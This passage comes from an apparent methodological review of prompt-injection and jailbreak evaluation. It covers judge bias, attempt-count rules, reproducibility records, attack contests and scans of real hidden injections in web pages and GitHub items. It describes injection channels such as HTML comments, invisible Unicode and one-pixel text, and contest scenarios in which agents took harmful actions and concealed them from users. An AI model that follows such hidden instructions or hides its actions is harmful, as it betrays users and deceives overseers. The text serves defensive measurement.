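In another test, they sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times, with no jailbreak technique. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. Anyone who reports a *k*-attempt rate for an elaborate payload should therefore compare it with the rate for a simple payload over the same number of attempts.

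Chouldechova and colleagues also prove that a judge with equal overall accuracy on two systems can still make them look different. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system the judge mostly misses successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the other it mostly reports false successes, which gives 60%. More runs would reduce the random error in these rates but would not correct the bias.

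The mathematical points apply to any success rate, including one for hidden injections. The effects may differ in size for hidden injections, because the experiments used old models and direct requests.

### Requiring the attack to succeed every time

A *k*-attempt rate counts a case as a success if any attempt works. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), which counts a jailbreak only if all *k* evaluations return "harmful". They tested four jailbreak methods on five open models, with two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges.

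Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one method, PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, the ASR did not fall. The drop therefore came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, and it doesn't show that the attacks worked only some of the time. Under the ten-verdict rule, the ASR for another method, Crescendo, was 32% with the judge's temperature at 1.0, compared with 86% at zero.

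Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates the ASR. A lower ASR under their stricter rule, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row, is not enough to show this, because requiring more verdicts can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. If the judge labels a truly harmful response as harmful 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of passing all ten times, so the rule would miss most successes of this kind. A majority vote over several verdicts would reduce the effect of randomness without favouring either answer. A judge at temperature zero would usually give the same verdict each time, although that verdict could still be wrong.

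The size of the drop is also uncertain. The paper refers to an evaluation set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, changing one verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points. The confidence intervals treat five attack runs on the same prompt as independent, so clustering probably makes them too narrow. However, the order of the methods stayed the same as the required number of verdicts rose, which suggests that this kind of judge error may affect rankings less than rates.

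Consistency is still worth measuring in a test of hidden channels, by rerunning the whole system instead of judging one output repeatedly. Suppose a team runs 100 pages five times through each of two channels. In channel A, ten pages produce "quartz" every time and the others never do. In channel B, 50 pages produce it once and the rest never do.

| Measure | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
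| Average over single runs | 10% | 10% |
| Pages with at least one success in five | 10% | 50% |
| Pages with five successes in five | 10% | 0% |

The average gives the expected number of successes if many users each open one of these pages once. The middle row is more relevant to an attacker who can retry the same page and needs only one success. The last row shows how many pages a developer could use to reproduce the attack reliably while looking for the cause.

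## What must be recorded for another team to obtain the same rate?

Suppose a team finds "quartz" in 24 of 200 summaries of the tomato page. Six months later, a second team repeats the test and finds it in 3 of 200. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The provider may have updated the model, the second team's parser may drop comments, or the first team may have miscounted. The second team can find out which only if the first team kept good records.

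### Recomputing, rerunning and repeating

*Recomputing* a rate means scoring the first team's saved outputs again. The second team needs those outputs, the judge and the rule for deciding which runs are valid. If the judge is rule-based, the second team should get exactly the same rate. Recomputing can reveal a counting mistake, but it can't reveal that a file never contained the payload.

*Rerunning* the test means putting the same files through the same system, so the other team needs the files and a record of every version and setting. The new rate should match the old one within the random variation expected for that number of runs.

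*Repeating* the finding means checking whether a claim, such as "comments work less well than visible text", holds for new pages, payloads or models. For this, another team needs the original files less than a full account of how the first team built the channel, chose its cases and defined success. If the claim fails on a new model, the original result may still be correct for the old one.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) list the minimum records needed to check reported numbers and repeat an evaluation. These include every prompt and response in order, failed calls and retries, and the judge's original scores. They do not claim to have all of these records for their own experiments.

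Published descriptions can be enough to rebuild an attack. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn papers on 30 jailbreak attacks into working code. The success rates they obtained were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. In this average, a rate 20 points too high would cancel out one 20 points too low, so the average absolute difference would be more informative.

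### What can change between two runs

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark, published the jailbreak prompts used in its tests, including some from GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. After the release, the success rate of the GCG prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A team that reran the prompts then could have wrongly concluded that the original rate was a mistake.

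Reports on hosted models need to include the test dates. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) gives its test window as 20 August to 10 September 2025, explaining that providers can alter models and safety layers without a public version number. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, checked the version label that the service returned with each call and treated any mismatch as a failed call. This check detects a model change only if the provider also changes the label.

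A team that runs a downloaded model has more control. According to *SoK* (2025), which presents a framework for testing prompt attacks, fixed seeds and settings allow exact replay if the hardware and software also stay the same. Even for an open model, the host can affect the success rate. *JailbreakBench* reports that rates differed by up to 1–3% between its developers' own machines and a hosting service.

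Failed calls to a model can be mistaken for a change in its behavior. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, the logs recorded 91 overload errors from Anthropic's servers as refusals by Claude. If a team tested injections in comments when the servers were busy and injections in alt text when they were quiet, such errors could make comments look safer. The log should therefore keep the original error message.

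Settings that seem minor can determine whether the model receives the payload. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran two of their models with a context length of 2,048 tokens. If a second team used the same model and temperature but a longer context, its model could receive a payload at the end of a long page that the first setup would cut off. The software around the model can also shorten its input. In the 400-run study, hosted models received only the opening instructions and the last ten messages, while a local model received the whole conversation.

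A team needs to record the versions of its parser, browser and OCR software because an update can change which hidden text they pass on. If the system uses retrieval, the team also needs to save a copy of the index. BM25, for example, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so adding unrelated pages can push the chunk with the payload out of the top five. Guo and Wei give the version and settings of their BM25 software, but not the version of the parser that supplied its text.

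For an agent, the team must also record the system prompt and the tool definitions, since the model reads both. Ying and colleagues identify the exact source code of DeepSeek Harness by its commit, a label for one saved state of a codebase. They advise teams to rerun selected cases after changing prompts, tools, skills, parsers, model providers or permissions. If a team changes one of these at a time and reruns the same cases, it can see how each change affects the rate.

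### The judge and the choice of response

A different judge can change the rate even if the outputs stay the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and used three judges. For the method that translates requests into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases, which counted any response without one as a success; 62.7% with a trained classifier; and 2.7% with the language model Qwen3-30B, using the scoring instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. One reason for the gap is that many responses only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

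These are three different judges, so the results do not show how much an update to a single judge would matter. They do show why its name is not a sufficient record. StrongREJECT's developers had checked its accuracy with another model, and those checks do not carry over to Qwen3-30B. Small differences in the scoring code can matter too. The judge rates how specific and how convincing a response is, each from 1 to 5. If the response is not a refusal, its score is

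**(specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8**

and a score above 0.5 is a success. A response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If a second team instead divided the average rating by 5, the same response would score 0.6 and succeed. An earlier thesis on these experiments left the rescaling out of its printed equation, so a reader could easily make this mistake.

Some methods produced several responses to each request, and the judges handled them differently. The phrase search counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier judged only one response, which another model had selected, while Qwen3-30B scored them all and kept the highest score. Keeping the best of many responses also makes a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of 50 failed responses about 39.5% of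 the time.

Two methods tested on the model Vicuna even switched order when both were limited to five responses per request. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, had succeeded for 32% of requests with one response each, and a rewriting method had succeeded for 64% with up to 25. Under the five-response limit, DeepInception succeeded for 66% and the rewriting method for 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues never repeated the full experiment, so some of the reversal could be due to chance.

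Teams testing hidden channels also need to record the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, the number of responses, and the rule for choosing among them. *INFUSE* reports an average success rate of 19.6% from a language-model judge, while a rule-based check by Nguyen and colleagues gave 15.4%. Counting every response without a refusal as a success would be even less suitable there, because no model refused in more than 1.0% of runs. But the 93-point gap between judges in the jailbreak study may not carry over, because a log can show whether an email went to the tester's address, while it is partly a matter of opinion whether a response gives useful help with a harmful request.

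### Why the exact files matter

Two files can look identical on screen when only one contains the payload. Copying a web page's text from the browser omits its HTML comments. Some editors and messaging apps remove or replace invisible characters, and re-saving an image or PDF can rewrite its metadata. A second team that received a copy without the payload would measure a rate of zero and might wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack.

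If a program normalises Unicode while the test files are being shared, it could lower the success rate of injections that use zero-width characters, as the same cleaning did in OpenRAG-Soc. How often ordinary copying causes this is unknown, but it is easy to prevent. The first team can put the original files in a compressed archive and publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if any character changes. For a web page, the archive should include the stylesheets, because text that a stylesheet moves off the screen may become visible without it.

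If the rates still differ, the second team can help locate the cause by comparing its extracted text with the text in the first team's logs. If the two teams extracted different text from the same file, the cause is the parser or its settings. If the text matches, the cause lies later in the system.

### How repeatable are the results when nothing changes?

Wu and Lim measured repeatability on Jev, a commercial model that chooses an action from a fixed list and reports a probability for each option. They used 510 cases in which a tool's output contained an injected instruction. They sent each case five times in each of three separate runs, repeating the request byte for byte.

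The injection raised the average probability that Jev reported for the attacker's action by 0.0427, 0.0425 and 0.0428. These figures are not success rates. Wu and Lim also counted how many of the five calls chose the attacker's action, and this count matched between runs in 506 of the 510 cases.

The average success rate can stay the same between runs while individual results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, two runs could each produce "quartz" on 20 of 200 pages, with no page succeeding in both. A team should therefore report how many cases succeeded in both runs, in only one, and in neither.

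The agreement in 506 cases is also weaker evidence of repeatability than it seems, because in most of them Jev never chose the attacker's action. In one run, Jev chose it in 51 of 2,550 calls, and in 11 cases it did so at least three times out of five, so at most 29 cases in that run had any successes. Adding the four cases that differed between runs gives at most 33 in which the attack ever worked, and the count varied in at least 12% of those.

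The conditions also favoured consistent results, because all three runs used one version of a model that only picks from a list. An agent that writes text and calls several tools has more opportunities to act differently from one run to the next.

### Should the test cases be public?

Another team can check and rerun a test most easily if all its files are public. But developers can then train a model on the payloads or filter out their exact wording, which lowers the measured rate without making the system safer against new attacks. Detailed payloads can also help real attackers. If the files stay private, outsiders can't tell whether they were sound or whether the judge was right. Outsiders also need to know which model was tested. Nobody else can rerun the *pikit* test, despite its detailed logs, because Ying and colleagues don't name the model.

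One compromise is to publish some test cases and keep others private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. For hidden channels, a team could publish complete files with harmless canaries and hold back other files with different payload wordings. Suppose injections in comments succeed 12% of the time on both sets, and after an update the rates are 1% on the public set and 11% on the private one. The developer has probably blocked the public wordings. If both rates fall to 1%, the parser may have started to remove comments, which would be a real improvement.

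Another compromise is to let auditors inspect private material. For their jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and the overall results. They withhold the attack prompts and code, but authorised reviewers can inspect these along with the outputs and human labels. So far, a member organisation of the consortium has reviewed the attack code. An outside auditor would be more independent. The team could also publish a hash of the private set before testing, so that an auditor could later confirm it had not changed.

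Some organisations update their test cases instead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts, and its developers plan to update it repeatedly. New cases are harder to train against, but they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Running both sets on the same system at each update would show how much of a change in the rate comes from the cases.

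An outside evaluator can also write new attacks. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with injections from its own attacking model. The report warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between models, because the attacking model had trained against Claude models and a replayed session can make a different model behave unexpectedly. Another team would need access to the same version of the attacking model to repeat such a test.

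### A record for one cell

The table below lists what to report for one combination of channel and mode. The last column gives the details from Ying and colleagues' paper for hidden Unicode in file mode, which had the highest channel rate in the DeepSeek Harness test. Their published code may include some of the details missing from the paper.

| Item | What to report | Hidden Unicode, file mode |
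|---|---|---|
| Result | Successes, valid runs and interval | 116 of 455 (25.5%); no interval |
| Excluded runs | Errors, retries and the rule for valid runs | Not stated for this channel |
| Dates | First and last run | Not stated; agent code dated 13 August 2026 |
| Model | Exact version and host | deepseek-v4-flash through a local proxy; no version |
| Sampling | Temperature, seed, output limit and context length | Not stated |
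| Agent | Code version, system prompt and tool definitions | Commit 47f943859bef; no prompt or full tool definitions |
| User task | Exact wording | Not stated |
| Channel | How the payload is encoded, and the view in which it is hidden | Not stated |
| Files | Archive and hashes | Link to code; no hashes |
| Parser | Name, version and settings | Not stated |
| Retrieval | Copy of the index and settings | A tool returns the planted content |
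| Payloads and objectives | Full list, or a sample and the selection rule | 13 wordings and 35 objectives; described but not listed in full |
| Defence | Exact configuration | None described |
| Survival | Share of payloads that reach the model, with an example of the extracted text | Not reported for this channel; no example |
| Controls | Clean, visible and format control rates | Not reported |
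| Judge | Version, rules and choice of response | Rule-based; criteria described |
| Repeatability | Agreement case by case | One run per combination |
| Saved outputs | Location and access | One trace per run, listed as a local artefact |

Another team could recompute the 25.5% from the saved traces and the judge's code. To rerun the experiment, they would also need the model's version and settings. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so a team could run a fixed copy, but the paper doesn't say whether the local proxy connected to a copy of those weights or to a hosted service.

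The most serious gap is the missing example of extracted text. Without it, a second team can't tell whether its parser should decode the invisible characters or pass them on unchanged. The team might match every other item in the table and still test a different input under the same channel name.

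## Do benchmark rates carry over to adaptive attackers and deployed systems?

Another team can reproduce the success rate from a well-documented test, but an attacker may get a different rate. Attackers can rewrite payloads that fail, and a deployed system may rarely receive the kind of payload used in the test. Several studies have measured what happens when people revise their attacks, and others have looked for hidden instructions in real web pages and software projects.

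### What happens when attackers revise their payloads?

Guo and Wei repeated their OpenRAG-Soc test on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums, with at most 105 pages from any one domain. They used the original payloads first, then a set of adaptive ones. The rates are percentages.

| Defence | Original payloads | Adaptive payloads | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 22.7 | 28.9 | 6.2 |
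| Unicode normalisation | 19.1 | 22.2 | 3.1 |
| HTML cleaning | 12.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| All defences | 4.3 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

The defences ranked in the same order with the adaptive payloads as with the original ones. The success rate rose by almost the same proportion with all defences in place (26%) as with no added defence (27%), although the absolute increase was much smaller. The full set of defences therefore prevented about 81% of successes with either set of payloads. A team that tested only the original payloads would have chosen the right defence but underestimated the adaptive success rate by about a fifth.

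The adaptation in this test was probably mild. The attackers knew about the channels but not the system's prompts, and Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the prompts to future work. They don't describe how the payloads changed or give intervals for these rates. The rise from 4.3% to 5.4% is small compared with the errors their judge made in the audit. They report results only by defence, so the test can't show whether adaptation helps some channels more than others, which could change their ranking.

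### A contest to attack an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of adaptation, a public contest in which 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised email. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the model, get past any detector and trigger the email tool with the right arguments. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each attempt had passed, but they couldn't see the model's output. They made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct prompts.

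About 3,000 of the 371,000 attempts in the first phase (0.8%) succeeded. Of the 180,000 attempts the defences did not detect, 1.7% met the objective. Of the 183,000 they did detect, 11.7% would have met it if nothing had blocked them. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which wording that evades a detector tends to be less effective on the model.

The low success rate per attempt understates how often persistent attackers succeeded. At one level, the attacker had to make GPT-4o-mini find a figure in another email and send it out. Of the teams that tried this against a text classifier, 60% eventually succeeded, compared with 17% of those that tried it against all the defences combined. Across levels, and counting only teams that succeeded, the average number of attempts before the first success was 89 against the text classifier and 506 against a language-model judge. Like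 the 15-attempt rates for Claude Opus 5, these results need to be reported with the number of attempts.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks against models the participants had not targeted. They compared the results with published rates on older benchmarks, most of which use a few fixed templates. All rates are percentages.

| Model | Contest attacks | Older benchmarks |
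|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 0 to 22, depending on the benchmark |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0 | Not given |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0 | Under 5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8 | At most 0.2 on agent benchmarks |

Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, yet its attack success rate rose from under 5% on template attacks to 32% in the replay, so low scores on template attacks may not hold against other attacks. But better wording may not explain the whole gap. The replay counted any unauthorised tool call as a success, which is easier than completing every step of the contest. The rate also depends on which prompts are used, and replaying those that have already worked on one model will usually give a higher rate than replaying everything people tried. The full dataset includes many prompts that never worked, while one subset has about 29,000 that triggered the tool and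 another has about 3,000 that also evaded the defences.

The replay also used fixed payloads, since nobody revised the attacks for the new models. It shows that a large, varied set of attacks written by people can expose weaknesses that a few templates miss. An attacker who could revise the prompts against GPT-5 might succeed more than 22.8% of the time.

The contest doesn't compare channels, because every payload was in an email's subject or body. Some participants disguised their wording, but the contest did not test the same payload in both hidden and visible text.

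### The Gray Swan competition

The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covered more kinds of agent. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers, from Gray Swan, AI companies and government institutes, wrote 41 scenarios, each with one fixed place for the payload. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user an answer that did not reveal it. Lee, Kim and Lee would call this a covert success, though the payload itself did not have to be hidden.

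Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 concealed the action in 23.7% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore 17 times Opus 4.5's for concealed attacks, but only about eight times for harmful actions alone.

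The organisers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind because participants had more information than most real attackers: they could see the conversation before the attack and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. But the rates are averages over people with very different skills, and a small number of participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert might do better than the average even with less information. Attempts that participants never submitted for judging counted as failures, which lowers the rates. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is more relevant to a determined attacker. It was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini.

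The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, so Gemini was no longer the most vulnerable model. Success rates depended heavily on which model each attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built only from the Qwen attacks would have shown a success rate of zero against Opus 4.5, although participants broke it in about a third of the scenarios.

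Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with text-based tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Each type of agent had different tasks, objectives and places for the payload, so these differences can't be attributed to the channel. The three adaptive studies therefore provide little evidence about which hidden channel a determined attacker would prefer.

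### How common are hidden instructions in real content?

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, including some found through two search services for internet-connected machines. About 87% were not visible to a person. Most of the rest had disappeared from their pages before the visibility check, and only 236 were definitely visible.

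Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. The channel benchmarks did not test this location. Another 1,996 injections were in structured data, such as the descriptions that sites write for search engines, and 675 were in comments. Of all the injections, 8,469 were meant to make an automated reader produce useless output, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. In the main web sample, site operators had added about 81% of the injections, often to deter AI systems from collecting their content.

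These counts are lower bounds, because a phrase search misses unusual wording, other languages and text in images. They may also distort comparisons between channels if people word their injections differently in each one.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* looked for hidden text directly instead of searching for phrases. Nakibly and Babo, who wrote it, work for Radware, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. They scanned 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. The counts fall steeply as the definition narrows.

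| What the item contains | Number of items | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, after removal of routine software markers | 4,902,477 | 3.4% |
| Hidden text addressed to an AI agent | 2,281 | 16 per million |
| A hidden attack on someone else's agent | 43 | 1 in 3.3 million |

Only about one in 2,150 items with hidden text addressed an AI agent. Most of the others contained notes to human editors, disabled text or markers for other software. Of the 2,281 items that did address an agent, two-thirds were messages from projects to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had claimed a task. Others asked agents to identify themselves or told them which language to use in a review. Treating the share of items with hidden text (3.4%) as the prevalence of prompt injection would overstate the number of attacks by a factor of more than 100,000.

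Nakibly and Babo used language models to screen the hidden text and reviewed the remaining candidates by hand. The manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the models had labelled as attacks, and it could not find attacks that the models had missed.

The study doesn't show which channels people use most in issues and comments, because its software searched those only for HTML comments. It searched project README files for invisible Unicode, hidden styling and white text in formulas as well. Of the 107 projects whose README had hidden text for AI agents, 105 used HTML comments and one used invisible Unicode. Invisible Unicode was the most successful channel in file mode in the DeepSeek Harness test, but almost nobody seems to use it in README files, so a channel's success rate in a benchmark is a poor guide to how often people choose it.

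### Do the injections found in real content work?

Khodayari and colleagues tested real injections in four page formats, and models followed them most often in plain text. The small models accounted for much of the gap between plain text and the other formats. They followed 8.0% of injections in plain text (24 of 300 runs), while the other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4%.

The paper attributes the difference between formats to the structure that plain text removes. HTML shows that an instruction is in a comment or hidden by a style, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the formats also differ in which payloads they deliver. Of the four, only the raw response includes HTTP headers, so a payload in a header could not reach the model in the other three. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to calculate the success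 rate from only the runs in which the payload reached the model.

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five models, each acting as the type of agent the attack targeted, with recording stand-ins for the tools. GPT-5.6-Luna carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%), and GPT-5.6-Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none. With the HTML comments removed, no model took the attacker's action. This clean control shows that the hidden comments caused the eight successes. They ran no control with the text visible, so the result doesn't show whether hiding it made the attacks more or less effective.

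The samples are small. The 95% interval for eight successes in 43 is about 10% to 33%, and zero in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because 11 of the 43 attacks were copies of the same trap from a single account. Some models with zero successes also failed at the user's task in some runs. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs. Each model gave only one response per attack and the system prompts were approximations, so the rates don't describe the agents that the attackers were targeting.

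A live test does not have to imitate deployed systems, but its results can be hard to interpret. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test in which pages on Martin Monperrus's website contained white, one-pixel text for 11 days in April 2026. The text contained instructions for AI agents to visit a logging address and include both a code for the prompt version and the agent's own name. Excluding test visits, the log held 48 requests, of which 11 included the code and none included both.

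The experiment does not report how many times an AI system read one of the pages, which is the denominator needed for a success rate. Dividing 11 by the 48 visits to the logging address would give 23%, but this would be wrong because those visits leave out any system that read the hidden text and ignored it.

The 11 requests may not show obedience either. Web crawlers routinely collect addresses from a page's source and visit them without using a language model to interpret the text. OpenAI's crawler sent the code but left the name blank or sent the placeholder from the hidden text, as a program that copied the address would. The experiment counts this as following the instruction, although it treats similar visits from ByteDance's crawler as mechanical. A format control could help settle the question. The tester would put the same address in white text on some pages, with no request to visit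 it, and compare how often crawlers fetched it.

The experiment assigned its three wordings at random, but all of them used white text, so it doesn't compare channels either. It ended when someone reported the hidden text to the hosting provider as a policy violation. Anyone planning a longer live test should get the host's permission first.

### Prevalence, exposure and success

Field studies measure three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Prevalence* is the share of pages or files that contain a payload. *Exposure* is how often a payload reaches a particular system's model. *Success* is the share of those exposures in which the system meets the attacker's objective. The number of successful attacks over some period is

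**items the system reads × share with a payload × share of payloads that reach the model × share that succeed**

Suppose a browsing agent reads a million pages a month and those pages resemble Khodayari and colleagues' main sample. About eight of them will contain an injection. If half the injections are in headers that the agent discards, four reach the model. If the model follows 4% of those, about one injection succeeds every six months.

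This estimate would be badly wrong for an agent that attackers have singled out. Four of the 43 GitHub attacks were in a single project, Google's Gemini CLI, which had about 28,900 issues and pull requests by August 2026. That is at least one attack per 7,200 items, more than 400 times the average across GitHub. More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent that the targeted project ran, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had chosen these targets.

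An agent's exposure depends on what it reads as well as on how prevalent the payloads are. An agent that processes every new issue will encounter each attack soon after it appears, but one that never opens old issues won't encounter the payloads in them. Nakibly and Babo mention one platform that removes HTML comments before its agent reads an item, so that agent is never exposed to payloads hidden in them.

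An attack's success rate doesn't determine how common it is. Attacks with a high rate may be rare because attackers don't know about the channel or prefer one that is easier to use, while attacks with a low rate may be common because adding a header to every page of a site takes almost no effort. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of a low success rate, because the system may never have received a payload, or may have followed one without anyone noticing.

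### Are tests with fixed payloads still useful?

The main argument for fixed payloads is that they let researchers identify what caused a change in results. Between the two phases of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated several detectors, added defensive instructions, cleaned the input and blocked text that resembled earlier attacks. In the second phase, nobody succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. They acknowledge they can't say how much each update to the defences contributed, and the participants and their attacks had also changed.

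Replaying saved attacks shows more clearly how well individual detectors work. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught, counting only attacks that had triggered the email tool. TaskTracker is a probe that reads a model's internal activations.

| Detector | Attacks from phase 1 | Attacks from phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4 | 42.5 |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8 | 48.7 |
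| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1 | 89.6 |
| Language-model judge | 99.4 | 96.5 |

The updated classifier caught 7.4 percentage points more of the phase 1 attacks than the old one did. Because both classifiers faced the same attacks, the update must have caused the improvement. Teams rerun regression tests like this after every change to see whether anything has become worse.

The same table also shows why evaluations shouldn't rely on fixed payloads. The updated classifier caught 67.8% of the old phase 1 attacks but only 48.7% of the new ones, a drop of 19.1 percentage points and more than twice what the update had gained. A developer who tested it only on the phase 1 attacks would have overestimated how well it detects new ones. The effect varies by defence, and TaskTracker did better on the new attacks.

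Supporters of fixed tests can reply that adaptive results depend on who is attacking and how hard they try. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that teams often worked on one problem for a long time and then reused a successful attack on others, which distorts comparisons of the raw rates. Alt text may score higher than comments in a contest because a talented participant happened to choose it. Allowing the same number of attempts on each channel reduces this problem but doesn't remove differences in skill. Fixed tests can also be kept current by adding attacks from the latest contest.

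Critics can answer that saved attacks tend to work better against the systems they were written for, as the Qwen and Opus 4.5 replays showed. A low success rate for saved attacks therefore can't support a claim that a system is safe, even when the set is new.

Both objections are weaker when a test measures only whether a payload reaches the model. If a parser deletes every HTML comment, rewording the comment won't help an attacker, so a fixed canary is enough to test the parser. Wording matters much more to whether the model follows a payload that reaches it, and a few fixed payloads may miss the ones that work. A team can therefore use fixed files to check which payloads get through after each software update, and adaptive attackers to find out how the model responds.

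An attacker who learns that a parser deletes comments can also move the payload to alt text, metadata or the visible page. An adaptive test of hidden channels should therefore let attackers choose both the channel and the wording, and record every attempt by channel. The contests fixed where the payload went, so they show how well people can improve a payload but not which channel they would try next.
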